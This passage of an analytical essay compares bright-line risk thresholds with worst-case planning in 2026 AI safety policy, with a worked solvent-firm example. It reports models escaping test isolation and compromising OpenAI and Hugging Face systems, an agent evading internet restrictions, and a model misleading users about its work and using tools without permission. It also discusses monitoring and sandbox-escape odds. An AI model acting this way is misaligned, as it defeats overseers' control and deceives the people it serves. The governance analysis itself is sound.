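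The threshold still seems to have been a burden on OpenAI, which wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI also wanted to sell the functions it restricted; Fortune (2026) reported that the company saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. But nobody can say how much of the delay the threshold caused, because OpenAI was also responding to a serious incident in July.

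OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would rewrite the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's view that the document, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It therefore judged its most dangerous model so far by rules it had called outdated two weeks earlier. Changing the rules partway through the assessment would have been worse, because outsiders could not have told whether the change was an improvement or an excuse.

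### Harm during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

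A rule about release could not have prevented this, because OpenAI was not releasing anything. Testers often have to weaken a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, as they did with gpt-oss. A model may therefore be most dangerous to others while it is being tested, and safeguards that a threshold triggers only after the test result do not reduce that danger.

The framework did cover some harm before release, requiring safeguards for wide internal use of models rated High for cyber capability and for the development of models rated Critical. But the development requirement did not yet apply to the models that broke out, because the first model OpenAI classified as Critical was Astra, which had no part in the incident. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, as chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters, the company had underestimated what it could do. A capability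 threshold has the same weakness during development, since its safeguards apply only once somebody has recognised what the model can do.

OpenAI later tested the safeguards that its commercial products had in July and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. If that is right, the company already had adequate safeguards but had not applied them to the experiment.

OpenAI then extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning, and all evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Software inspects the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Staff are then expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a likely serious violation is a false alarm.

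The rule is a bright line with a very short deadline, and it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. It still allows about an hour between the first sign of trouble and a pause, during which a fast-working model can do a great deal. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring uses an estimated 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

### Promises that depend on rivals

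In earlier policies, Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published plans for safety work and regular risk reports.

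Anthropic presented this as a collective-action problem, in which each company would accept a restriction that applied to everyone but would lose by accepting it alone. If the most careful developer stops and the others continue, the careless ones determine how fast development proceeds, and the public may be no safer.

Suppose two developers sell similar models that together do 100 units of expected harm a year. If one stops, most of its customers go to the other, so the harm falls only to 90 and the company that stopped loses 30. If both stop, the harm falls to zero and each loses only 10, because neither loses customers to the other. Even a company that cares about public harm as much as its own losses will not stop alone, since it would lose 30 to prevent 10, but it would stop if the other did too.

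The example assumes that the rival's decision is already fixed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices because recruits and customers value them. If a pause can spread in the same way, stopping alone is worth more than it first appears. Let q be the probability that the rival follows:

expected cost to the company: 30 × (1 − q) + 10 × q

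expected harm prevented: 10 × (1 − q) + 100 × q

Stopping is worthwhile if q, the chance that the rival follows, is above 2/11, or about 18 per cent. Anthropic and its critics disagree mainly about how high q is, and Amodei's belief in the Race to the Top is an argument for a higher figure.

Critics also object that a promise to pause only when ahead gives no protection in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. The company itself judges how large its lead is. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on the blog thezvi, replies that Amodei does not explain how the company would find this out or why it would then stop.

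Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has also had an exception that applies when a rival is less careful. It affects how strong OpenAI's safeguards must be, while Anthropic's exception affects whether Anthropic stops. Under either exception, a company can follow a less careful rival without breaking its published policy. OpenAI justified releasing Astra by the strength of its own safeguards.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* had already found in December 2025 that developers sometimes weakened their commitments without clear justification and kept discretion at key points. Karnofsky (2024) makes a serious case for frequent revision in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, comparing these policies to early versions of a product, which a company releases, finds faults in and improves. He suggests that critics should ask how often a company revises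 its framework and whether it eventually settles the questions it left open.

This reasoning supports changing a test that has become too easy, or dropping a danger that turned out to be unrealistic, because the developer has learned something about the hazard. It is weaker support for removing a duty to pause because competition has increased. More competition doesn't make the models safer, and the promise to pause was meant to hold under competitive pressure.

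### Halts without a threshold

Some of the longest halts of 2026 were not triggered by a capability threshold. In September, an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions during training and consulted a public chatbot. In response, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, at what it called "a real competitive cost".

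In the same month, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. The Wall Street Journal interviewed Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, and thezvi quotes the article at length in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The new model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misleading users about what it had or had not done. It was also more prone to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

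Neither fault would have triggered a capability threshold, because a model can be as good at hacking as its predecessor but much less honest about what it is doing. Developers who want a rule for such cases need a separate limit on behaviour, such as a maximum rate of deception in a set of tests.

The decision is weaker evidence of self-restraint than it first appears. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Companies withhold bad products even without a safety policy. OpenAI also hoped to keep training from the same base model, so it kept most of the work behind the cancelled release.

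Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as an ordinary business decision. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. The company wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what people intend. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), the delay would last at least six weeks, no safety incident had prompted it, and Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

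Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it was better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay. Dozens of technical employees had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were due to join them. The company did all this less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when it had good reason to show investors rapid growth.

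Anthropic dropped its duty to pause in February and paused anyway in November, which could be cited in favor of discretion over fixed rules. But the company was not behind at the time of its last comparison, and in late September Thezvi thought it had a clear edge at the high end and had room to hold back. The delay is therefore evidence of what Anthropic does when it has a lead, a case in which version 3.0 still left room for a pause. It is little evidence of what the company would do if it were behind.

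Not every developer slowed down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while OpenAI had recently paused and Anthropic was delaying its next training run. Google may have had no comparable problems to fix, but outsiders cannot tell. OpenAI says this is why it wants common standards, since it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply similar standards.

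### Safety cases

After its September incident, OpenAI relied on safety cases in its guidelines of 29 September to decide when training could continue. This approach requires the developer to argue convincingly that a particular run is acceptable before it goes ahead, whereas a threshold requires the developer to add safeguards once a model proves dangerous enough.

Such an argument starts with one main claim and breaks it into smaller ones that evidence can support. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model will not damage anyone else's systems. OpenAI's guidelines rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring, which suggests three supporting claims. In an invented example, the evidence shows that:

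- the model has a 1 in 10 chance of attempting something harmful during the run;
- an attempt has a 1 in 20 chance of getting out of the sandbox, the sealed environment in which the model works;
- a model that gets out has a 1 in 50 chance of escaping the monitors' notice until it has done damage.

If the three are independent, the chance of damage is:

1/10 × 1/20 × 1/50 = 1 in 10,000

If any model that can escape the sandbox can also deceive the monitors, the third layer adds no protection and the chance is 1 in 200. A reviewer should therefore check most carefully whether the layers could fail together, as nuclear engineers learned to do with their safety equipment.

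The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the evidence OpenAI has in mind. People and software check the training data so that the model does not earn rewards for cheating. Engineers repeatedly attack the sandbox using copies of the model taken from the training run, because later copies may find gaps that earlier ones missed. They keep records that an agent cannot alter. A live monitor alerts someone on duty and automatically pauses the run. The software that scores the model has no access to its step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to conceal its plans.

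This approach still uses bright lines. Developers should track how often a model realises it is being tested, and set levels of this awareness at which a run must stop. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist each have to approve a run, and staff can object in writing beforehand.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or customer use of a model. OpenAI also concedes that it cannot yet make these arguments fully rigorous, because models gain unexpected abilities as they become more capable. Thezvi considers the list a great improvement but doubts that completing it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that the list, like OpenAI's framework, covers only dangers somebody has already thought of. He would also count a blocked or abandoned attempt at harm as an incident, and would give the board and ordinary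 technical staff a say in approving runs.

Another critic, Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, objects that OpenAI assumes training must happen and then tries to minimize incidents. He thinks the public would expect OpenAI to train only if it can first guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems. Thezvi would accept some expected damage if it were limited and OpenAI could pay for it, but not if one escape could cause a catastrophe.

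### A line for every developer

A safety case doesn't help a careful developer if its rivals don't make one. On 22 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed limits that all frontier developers would observe. Altman endorsed the idea the same weekend. On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, included it in a company proposal, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

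Developers would agree on a first limit and promise not to build anything beyond it until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. They would then agree on the next limit. OpenAI wants the first milestone to be about how well people can monitor a model, because monitoring has become harder as models have become more capable. Pachocki gives the example of a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

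The limits would rest partly on perplexity. A model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Testers take text that the model has not seen in training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually followed:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(actual token)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

N is the number of tokens. Suppose a model gives the tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Its log-perplexity is about 0.77 and its perplexity about 2.15, so its average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of zero.

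The next table shows Pachocki's figures, with perplexity calculated from them on the assumption that he uses natural logarithms.

| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | New results in mathematics |
| Expected soon | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

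He argues that a measure of this kind will stay useful when tests of particular abilities become too easy. A limit on general ability also addresses the complaint that frameworks cover only listed dangers, because it would hold back a model with a dangerous skill that nobody had thought to test. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, thought it a much better measure than computing power alone, since much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently.

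Perplexity is hard to compare across laboratories and does not register step-by-step reasoning. Pachocki adds that it does not correspond to any task people care about. Pachocki also says that nobody knows the lowest possible score, and that small improvements will reflect larger jumps in ability as models approach it.

A limit based on perplexity could fail at its purpose because perplexity does not reflect progress made after pretraining. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until the end of 2025. Pachocki proposes using other measurements as well, and any restriction during those years would have had to rely almost entirely on them.

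The scores also depend on how a developer measures them. Programs split text into tokens in different ways, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Thezvi raises the concern that OpenAI changed its tokenization method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o without correcting the scores. Even an effect of 0.05 would be a third of the difference in score between GPT-4 and the model that produced new mathematics. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief has objected that laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, and that Google DeepMind researchers have objected that a low score does not prove accuracy.

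A limit would also reverse developers' incentives. They now want a low score because it shows that their model is good, but a developer near the limit would benefit from a high score and could get one by choosing a text that is harder to predict. A workable rule would therefore need an independent tester with its own secret text and direct access to each model.

Somebody would still have to choose the perplexity limit. Pachocki admits that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and he doesn't propose a first limit or a date. An official can't derive a perplexity limit from the harm a model might do, though one can at least try to derive a capability threshold that way. The limit would only reflect how far developers are willing to go before they can monitor their models better.

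### A waiting period set by law

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei calls for legislation with five elements: risk assessments that also cover training and internal use, mandatory testing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a link between the pace of development and the quality of safeguards. Government agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains that authorities could block a model's training or use if its abilities passed set thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards.

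In June, Anthropic had called for an agency patterned on the American aviation regulator, with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* says this earlier plan would have applied only to developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research.

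The speed limit would require a developer that finishes a more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later models, and an agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. He worries that each model could speed up work on the next until people can no longer follow what is happening.

Suppose that the first of a series of models takes 120 days to build, and that each one halves the time needed for the next:

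120 + 60 + 30 + 15 = 225 days for four models

Without a rule, all the models after the first four would together take at most another 15 days. With a 90-day wait after each model, the first four would take 495 days, and no developer could produce more than about four generations a year, however fast its models worked. With a 14-day wait, the first four would take only 267 days. In practice, some work would continue during the wait because researchers would keep using the older model.

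Anthropic has chosen a 14-day wait for itself, with an exception for safety research. Freedom Bunker reports that the rule already applies, while InfoCom describes it as a planned trial. A law would have to define what counts as a new model, because a developer that improves one system a little every day might never finish a new model and so never have to wait.

An authority's usefulness depends on the information it gets. Thezvi supports all five elements but asks how anyone would enforce them, since a company that wanted to mislead could easily write an acceptable risk report. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote one document to satisfy the California law and kept its own policy alongside it. He adds that the outside evaluators companies have already admitted lack the full access of an employee, partly because the companies want to protect their secrets.

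Others distrust the motives behind the proposal. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that rules designed for laboratories with many lawyers let established companies shut out newcomers, and that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would control AI. The revenue and spending limits in the June plan answer part of his objection, because a small company would fall below them, but they would not help a challenger that had just grown large enough to compete. A rule that benefits the company proposing it can still protect the public, but the company's interest is a good reason to let someone else draft the details.

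Some critics think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar of Texas and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

The same worry applies to Amodei's own proposal. He estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each waiting period delayed the Americans by its full length and Chinese developers did not wait, two to six waiting periods would use up that lead. Amodei would extend the lead by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cutting off Chinese access to foreign data centres and protecting the models' weights from theft. President Trump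 has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China could catch up.

An international agreement would remove the problem if each side could check that the other was complying. OpenAI has asked for international standards that would cover both openly published and closed models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, but its proposal of 30 November leaves open how they would be enforced. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. It could settle how to measure its members' models, but would have no power over developers that did not join.

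## Where the two approaches turn into each other

When OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August 2026, it was applying a threshold it had published sixteen months earlier and acting on the most alarming reading of incomplete tests. The pause fits both a bright line and worst-case planning, so one could reasonably ask whether these are separate approaches. The solvent firm's figures show that it takes little to make one rule give the other's answer.

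### Changing one number

The firm sold the solvent with safeguards under a 1 per cent limit on losses above 10, but withheld it under maximin. The last column of this table gives the worst outcomes when states less likely than 1 in 500 are left out.

| | Chance of a loss above 10 | Worst outcome | Worst outcome without the rarest states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell openly | 10% | −10,000 | −50 |
| Sell with safeguards | 0.1% | −2,000 | 40 |
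| Withhold | 0% | 0 | 0 |

If the board lowers the permitted probability from 1 per cent to zero, neither way of selling the solvent meets the limit, so the firm withholds it, as it would under maximin.

Suppose a worst-case planner decides to ignore states less likely than 1 in 500. The catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the planner ignores it. Selling with safeguards then has the best worst outcome, a gain of 40, so the planner chooses it, as the firm did under the 1 per cent limit.

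The first match depends on which losses the board treats as intolerable. If customers would otherwise buy an older solvent, so that withholding could lead to a loss of 3,000, every option has some chance of losing more than 10. The limit then rules out every option, while maximin still selects the safeguards, whose worst outcome is −2,000. To get the same answer from a zero limit, the board would have to forbid losses above 2,000 instead of 10, and it could find that figure only by doing the maximin calculation first.

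The planner's cut-off has a different weakness, which is that it depends on how the analyst lists the states. A catastrophe with a chance of 1 in 300 is likely enough to count. If the analyst lists it as a fire and a poisoning, each with a chance of 1 in 600, both fall below the cut-off and the firm sells. The planner can prevent this by ignoring each option's worst outcomes only up to a combined probability of 1 in 500. But then the planner is comparing the options' 99.8 per cent values at risk, which is the measure behind a chance constraint.

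### Deciding what is credible

A worst-case planner needs a cut-off between the scenarios to count and those to dismiss, because people can always describe something worse. Regulators have used phrases such as "maximum credible accident" for this cut-off. It is a threshold, even if nobody has written it down as a number.

A computer simulation can hide the cut-off in the number of runs. Suppose the solvent firm has a computer draw 299 states at random, using the probabilities in its table, and applies maximin to the states that come up. With that many draws, a state with a 1 per cent probability has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once. The catastrophe is ten times rarer, and its chance of appearing is:

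1 − 0.999²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.26

The firm would therefore withhold the solvent after about a quarter of such simulations and sell it with safeguards after the rest. With 3,000 draws, it would withhold the solvent about 95 per cent of the time. Whether the catastrophe counted as credible therefore depended largely on whoever chose the number of draws.

Planners who only want a shorter list of scenarios can merge some instead of dismissing them. Aigner, Denzler and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Reduction for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, group similar scenarios and plan for one representative of each group. For problems in which costs rise with the severity of the scenario, they prove a limit on how much worse the resulting choice can do, but that limit does not apply when a planner drops the catastrophic scenario altogether.

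The cut-off can also be a definition of what counts as severe harm. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The first version of the framework set a Critical threshold for a model persuasive enough to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Under the 2025 version, a model does not cross any threshold by being that persuasive. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm. Thezvi was unconvinced, and argued that OpenAI is still responsible even if society also needs to respond.

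Bright lines in turn depend on severe scenarios. The Federal Reserve sets a bank's capital requirement by imagining a deep recession, and developers write capability thresholds by imagining a novice who builds a weapon with a model's help. Engineers can also use a worst case as a simple way to meet a limit on probability. If the sea exceeds a certain height only once in 10,000 years on average, and a wall withstands every flood up to that height, high water will break the wall at most that often. Jiang and Guan (2013), in *Data-driven Chance Constrained Stochastic Program*, call this kind of design a conservative approximation of a chance constraint. It is conservative because the wall may survive some higher floods too.

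### A limit that must hold under every credible estimate

Statisticians and engineers have a rule that contains both approaches, the distributionally robust chance constraint. An ordinary chance constraint relies on one set of probabilities. The robust version requires an option to stay within the limit under every probability distribution in a set D:

choose the x with the largest expected value, among those for which Pr(loss above 10) ≤ 0.01 under every distribution in D

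D usually contains the best estimate and everything close to it. One way to measure closeness is to ask how much probability the analysts may have assigned to the wrong state. If that amount is m, the firm can test the safeguards in three steps:

1. Start with the best estimate, which puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent.
2. Move m from the untroubled state to the catastrophe, the most damaging mistake possible.
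3. Check whether the new chance is still at most 1 per cent.

| Probability possibly misplaced (m) | Highest chance of a loss above 10 with safeguards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | Sell with safeguards |
| 0.5 percentage points | 0.6% | Sell with safeguards |
| 0.9 percentage points | 1.0% | Sell with safeguards |
| 1 percentage point | 1.1% | Withhold |

Jiang and Guan proved that, for this measure of closeness, the robust rule is equivalent to an ordinary limit on the best estimate, lowered by m. The firm can therefore keep using its best estimate with a limit of 1 per cent minus m, or zero once m reaches 1 percentage point. With a limit of zero, the firm is doing pure worst-case planning, although the board's stated limit is still 1 per cent. Any option that could lose more than 10 in any listed state fails, even if the best estimate of the probability of such a loss is one in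 a billion.

This happens once the set allows for an error as large as the limit itself, which is far short of containing every possible distribution. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, misplacing a probability of 1 in 10,000 is enough. A legislator who sets a very strict limit for a poorly understood hazard may therefore ban it unintentionally if officials require the limit to hold under every credible estimate.

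Other ways of measuring closeness behave differently. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory, treats a distribution as far away if it makes a rare state many times more likely. If α is the original limit, α′ the tightened one and d the size of the set, Jiang and Guan's formula is:

d = α × ln(α/α′) + (1 − α) × ln((1 − α)/(1 − α′))

Tightening a 1 per cent limit to 0.1 per cent, which the safeguards only just meet, requires a d of about 0.014. A larger set tightens the limit further but never brings it to zero, so a sufficiently improbable catastrophe always passes. This seemingly technical choice determines whether a terrible outcome can ever be acceptable because it is improbable.

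The set can shrink as evidence accumulates. Jiang and Guan suggest making d inversely proportional to the number of observations, N. For the solvent's three states, at 95 per cent confidence, their method gives d ≈ 3/N. If the best estimate stays the same, the safeguards pass once the firm has about 213 observations. But a 1-in-1,000 catastrophe has only about a 19 per cent chance of appearing in a record that short. The method is a large-sample approximation, and it is least reliable for the rare state that matters most here.

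Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out a similar difficulty with sets of distributions defined only by features such as the mean and variance. Very different distributions can share those features, so the set always includes some that plentiful data would rule out. The planner again needs a cut-off for what is credible, now for distributions instead of events.

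Their survey also describes a link that covers expected shortfall, the average of the worst outcomes. Many such measures equal the worst expected value over some set of distributions. For the worst 1 per cent, the set contains every distribution that makes no state more than 100 times as likely as the best estimate does. The least favourable one raises the catastrophe from 0.1 to 10 per cent and puts the rest on the accident:

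with safeguards: 0.1 × −2,000 + 0.9 × 40 = −164

This is the shortfall the firm found earlier. A regulator who caps expected shortfall therefore sets a bright line and plans for a worst case in the same calculation.

### Acting on the worst plausible reading

Developers rarely write down a set of distributions, but they do something similar when test results are unclear. Suppose a developer adds safeguards if the chance that its model has crossed a threshold is above 2 per cent. Three competent testers put that chance at 0.5, 1 and 4 per cent. The average is about 1.8 per cent, so a developer that uses the average adds no safeguards. A developer that uses the worst plausible estimate, 4 per cent, adds them. But if its managers decide that the third tester isn't credible, the worst estimate falls to 1 per cent and the safeguards are no longer required, so the argument becomes about whose estimate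 counts rather than what the model can do.

A few days of evaluations could hardly establish that Astra met the Critical definition, so OpenAI at first acted on the possibility that it did. Until further tests settled the question, OpenAI used the threshold to define the ability that mattered and a worst-case judgement to decide which work could continue.

Vague wording has the same effect as unclear evidence. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the High cyber threshold refers to "automating" attacks, and that a model might help human hackers enormously before it could automate anything. Read literally, the threshold would not cover such a model. A cautious reader would treat it as crossed, but would have to decide how much help is too much because the drafters did not specify.

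Developers can also turn a worst-case assumption into a bright line. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, and concluded that frontier models should train with no live internet access. Because the company assumes the worst about a model's intentions, nobody has to estimate how dangerous a particular model is before applying the rule. An inspector can check whether the computers are connected.

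### How exceptions bring the weighing back

Suppose the solvent regulator's 1 per cent limit has an exception for products whose benefits clearly outweigh their risks. Every firm with a product over the limit then has a reason to apply. The solvent firm applies because open sale exceeds the limit, and it cites an expected value of 75.05 for open sale, compared with 73.96 for the safeguards. If the regulator agrees, it is deciding by expected value, as it would have without the limit. If it refuses, it has to explain why the benefits aren't large enough, which is the argument the limit was supposed to prevent.

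An exception with a fixed condition weakens a rule much less than an open-ended exception does. If the regulator exempts only sales to hospitals that have no substitute, an official can check whether the buyer is a hospital and whether a substitute exists. The rule is longer, but the official still doesn't compare benefits with harms. The exceptions that let OpenAI and Anthropic respond to less careful rivals are closer to the open-ended kind, because each company makes its own judgement, OpenAI about the overall risk and Anthropic about its lead.

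Adjustable limits raise the same issue. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's leaders want the proposed limits on superintelligence to move as confidence in safety techniques grows and as human abilities develop. These limits form a series of bright lines if developers agree beforehand on what they must demonstrate before each move. If growing confidence is enough to move a limit, developers will decide case by case, when the next model is nearly ready.

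### Testing whether the difference is empty

A sceptic could conclude that the two approaches differ only in their settings, and there is mathematical support for this. *Strengthened and Faster Linear Approximation to Joint Chance Constraints with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2024) studies planners who want the most robust option within a budget. They can minimise the permitted probability of failure, or fix it and make the set of distributions they plan for as large as possible. Both methods allow the same options, although enlarging the set gave slightly more robust choices in numerical tests.

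In the investment example in *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint* (2019), the size of the ambiguity set could be recast as a chance constraint if investors' strategies were bounded. Without those bounds, the chance constraint consistently did better than the worst-case approach.

The sceptic is right that anyone can make the two rules agree on a given table, but they need to know which answer they are aiming for. A fairer test fixes the settings first and then changes the facts. In the next table, one firm chooses the option with the highest expected value among those with at most a 1 per cent chance of a loss above 10. The other applies maximin, counting only states with a probability of at least 1 in 500.

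| Change to the original figures | Firm with the limit | Firm with the worst-case plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| Catastrophe has a chance of 1 in 200 | Safeguards | Withhold |
| Accident under open sale costs 10 instead of 50 | Open sale | Safeguards |
| Catastrophe with safeguards costs 200,000 | Withhold | Safeguards |

The firms agree on the original figures and disagree after every change. A 1 in 200 chance of an accident is within the limit but too high for the worst-case planner to ignore. When the accident is less severe, open sale falls within the limit, but the planner still prefers a worst outcome of 40 to one of −10. In the last row the planner is the one who sells, which may seem surprising. It has dismissed the catastrophe as too unlikely, so it never considers how bad it would be. The other firm withholds only because it compares expected values among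 the options within the limit.

A board could make the two approaches agree again after each change by choosing a new limit or a new cut-off. They merge completely only if the board is free to do this whenever it likes, and a board that does it for every product no longer has a rule fixed in advance.

### What difference remains

The two approaches still differ in when people make the judgement. Whoever sets a bright line decides how much risk is acceptable before seeing the product, while a worst-case planner often writes the scenarios for the product at hand. A planner can also commit in advance, as the Federal Reserve does when it publishes a recession scenario before running its stress test, but then can't add a danger that becomes apparent only during the assessment. A developer that wants its worst-case plan to be as firm as a bright line therefore has to fix the scenarios, or at least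 the procedure for adding new ones, before it has a model to sell.

The approaches also differ in who can check them. An inspector with an instrument can often check a limit, but checking a worst-case plan takes someone who knows the hazard well enough to notice what is missing, and such people may all work for the company or its rivals. The legal scholar Ruth Gavison wrote that an important function of rules is to limit powers and to enforce a desirable division of responsibility (Gavison (1991), in *Legal Theory and the Role of Rules*). The robust chance constraint makes such a division possible. A legislature can choose the permitted probability, because that is a question of values, and scientists can choose the set of distributions, because that is mostly a question of evidence. If one company chooses both, it can make a strict limit easier to meet by choosing a narrow set, and an outsider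 who sees only the limit will not notice.

The two approaches also treat low probabilities differently. Under a limit, a firm can win approval for a catastrophic product by showing that the catastrophe is unlikely enough, so it has a reason to pay for research into the probability. Under maximin without a cut-off, such research does not help, because the firm has to make the worst outcome less bad or show that it cannot happen.

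Finally, each approach can fail while everyone follows it correctly. Under a limit, the typical failure is a severe event that was just permitted. If the solvent with safeguards causes a catastrophe, nobody has broken the 1 per cent limit, and the estimate of 1 in 1,000 may even have been right. The event is still evidence about the estimate. Suppose the firm had been 90 per cent sure that the yearly chance was 1 in 1,000 and had given a 10 per cent chance to its being 1 in 20. After a catastrophe in the first year, the probability that the higher figure is correct becomes:

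(0.1 × 0.05) ÷ (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.85

The firm should then revise its estimate sharply and check the product against the limit again.

A worst-case plan typically fails because nobody listed a scenario, or because somebody removed it from the list. Fifty years without an accident would not have revealed the omission, and revising probabilities doesn't help because the planner never assigned one to the scenario. The best protection is a precaution that works against many causes at once, such as the height of the Onagawa plant above the sea or the rule against live internet access during training.
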